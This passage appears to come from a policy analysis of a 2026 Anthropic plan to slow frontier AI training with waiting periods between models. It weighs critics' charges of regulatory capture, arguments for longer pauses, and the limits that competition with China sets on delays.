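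Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version, with a 14-day wait. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to security during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

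The 18,000 repairs are relevant to the fifth premise because they show that a company can use a short delay to improve protection. They don't show how serious the issues were, or that Anthropic needed to delay training to find them.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, dismissed the plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Karpf had raised a related worry after Amodei's September essay, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He agreed that an unrestrained race gives companies bad incentives, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The November plan partly meets this objection by giving an agency power over the waiting period and leaving states free to pass stricter laws.

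The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of the plan better than others. Rich companies can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than small companies can. But the waiting period would restrict whichever company had just built the most capable model, while competitors that were behind could keep working. A leading company seeking an advantage would be unlikely to choose that rule by itself, though it might accept it in exchange for rules that suit it better.

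Other critics consider the plan far too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström argues this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). If six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a system nobody can stop, waiting 14 days with each generation gains 84 days in total. He thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

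By the same arithmetic, six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, enough to matter to an institution that needs 18 months to respond. This is an upper limit, because researchers would continue to make progress with older models. A longer wait also allows more testing. METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic would have fitted into a 90-day wait but not into the voluntary 14-day wait, which gives people little time to learn anything before the new model is used to develop its successor.

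How long a delay is worthwhile depends on how much safety research remains to be done. Amodei believes people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks reaching such a low risk would take many years of slower development, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

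Lifland's longer delay would sacrifice more benefits than Amodei's and carry a greater risk that another country does not join. But if Lifland is right about the research, delaying each model by a few months would postpone the danger without removing it. The lead over China also limits how long a plan that binds only American companies can delay them. If their Chinese competitors are months behind, American companies cannot wait for years unless those competitors agree to wait too.
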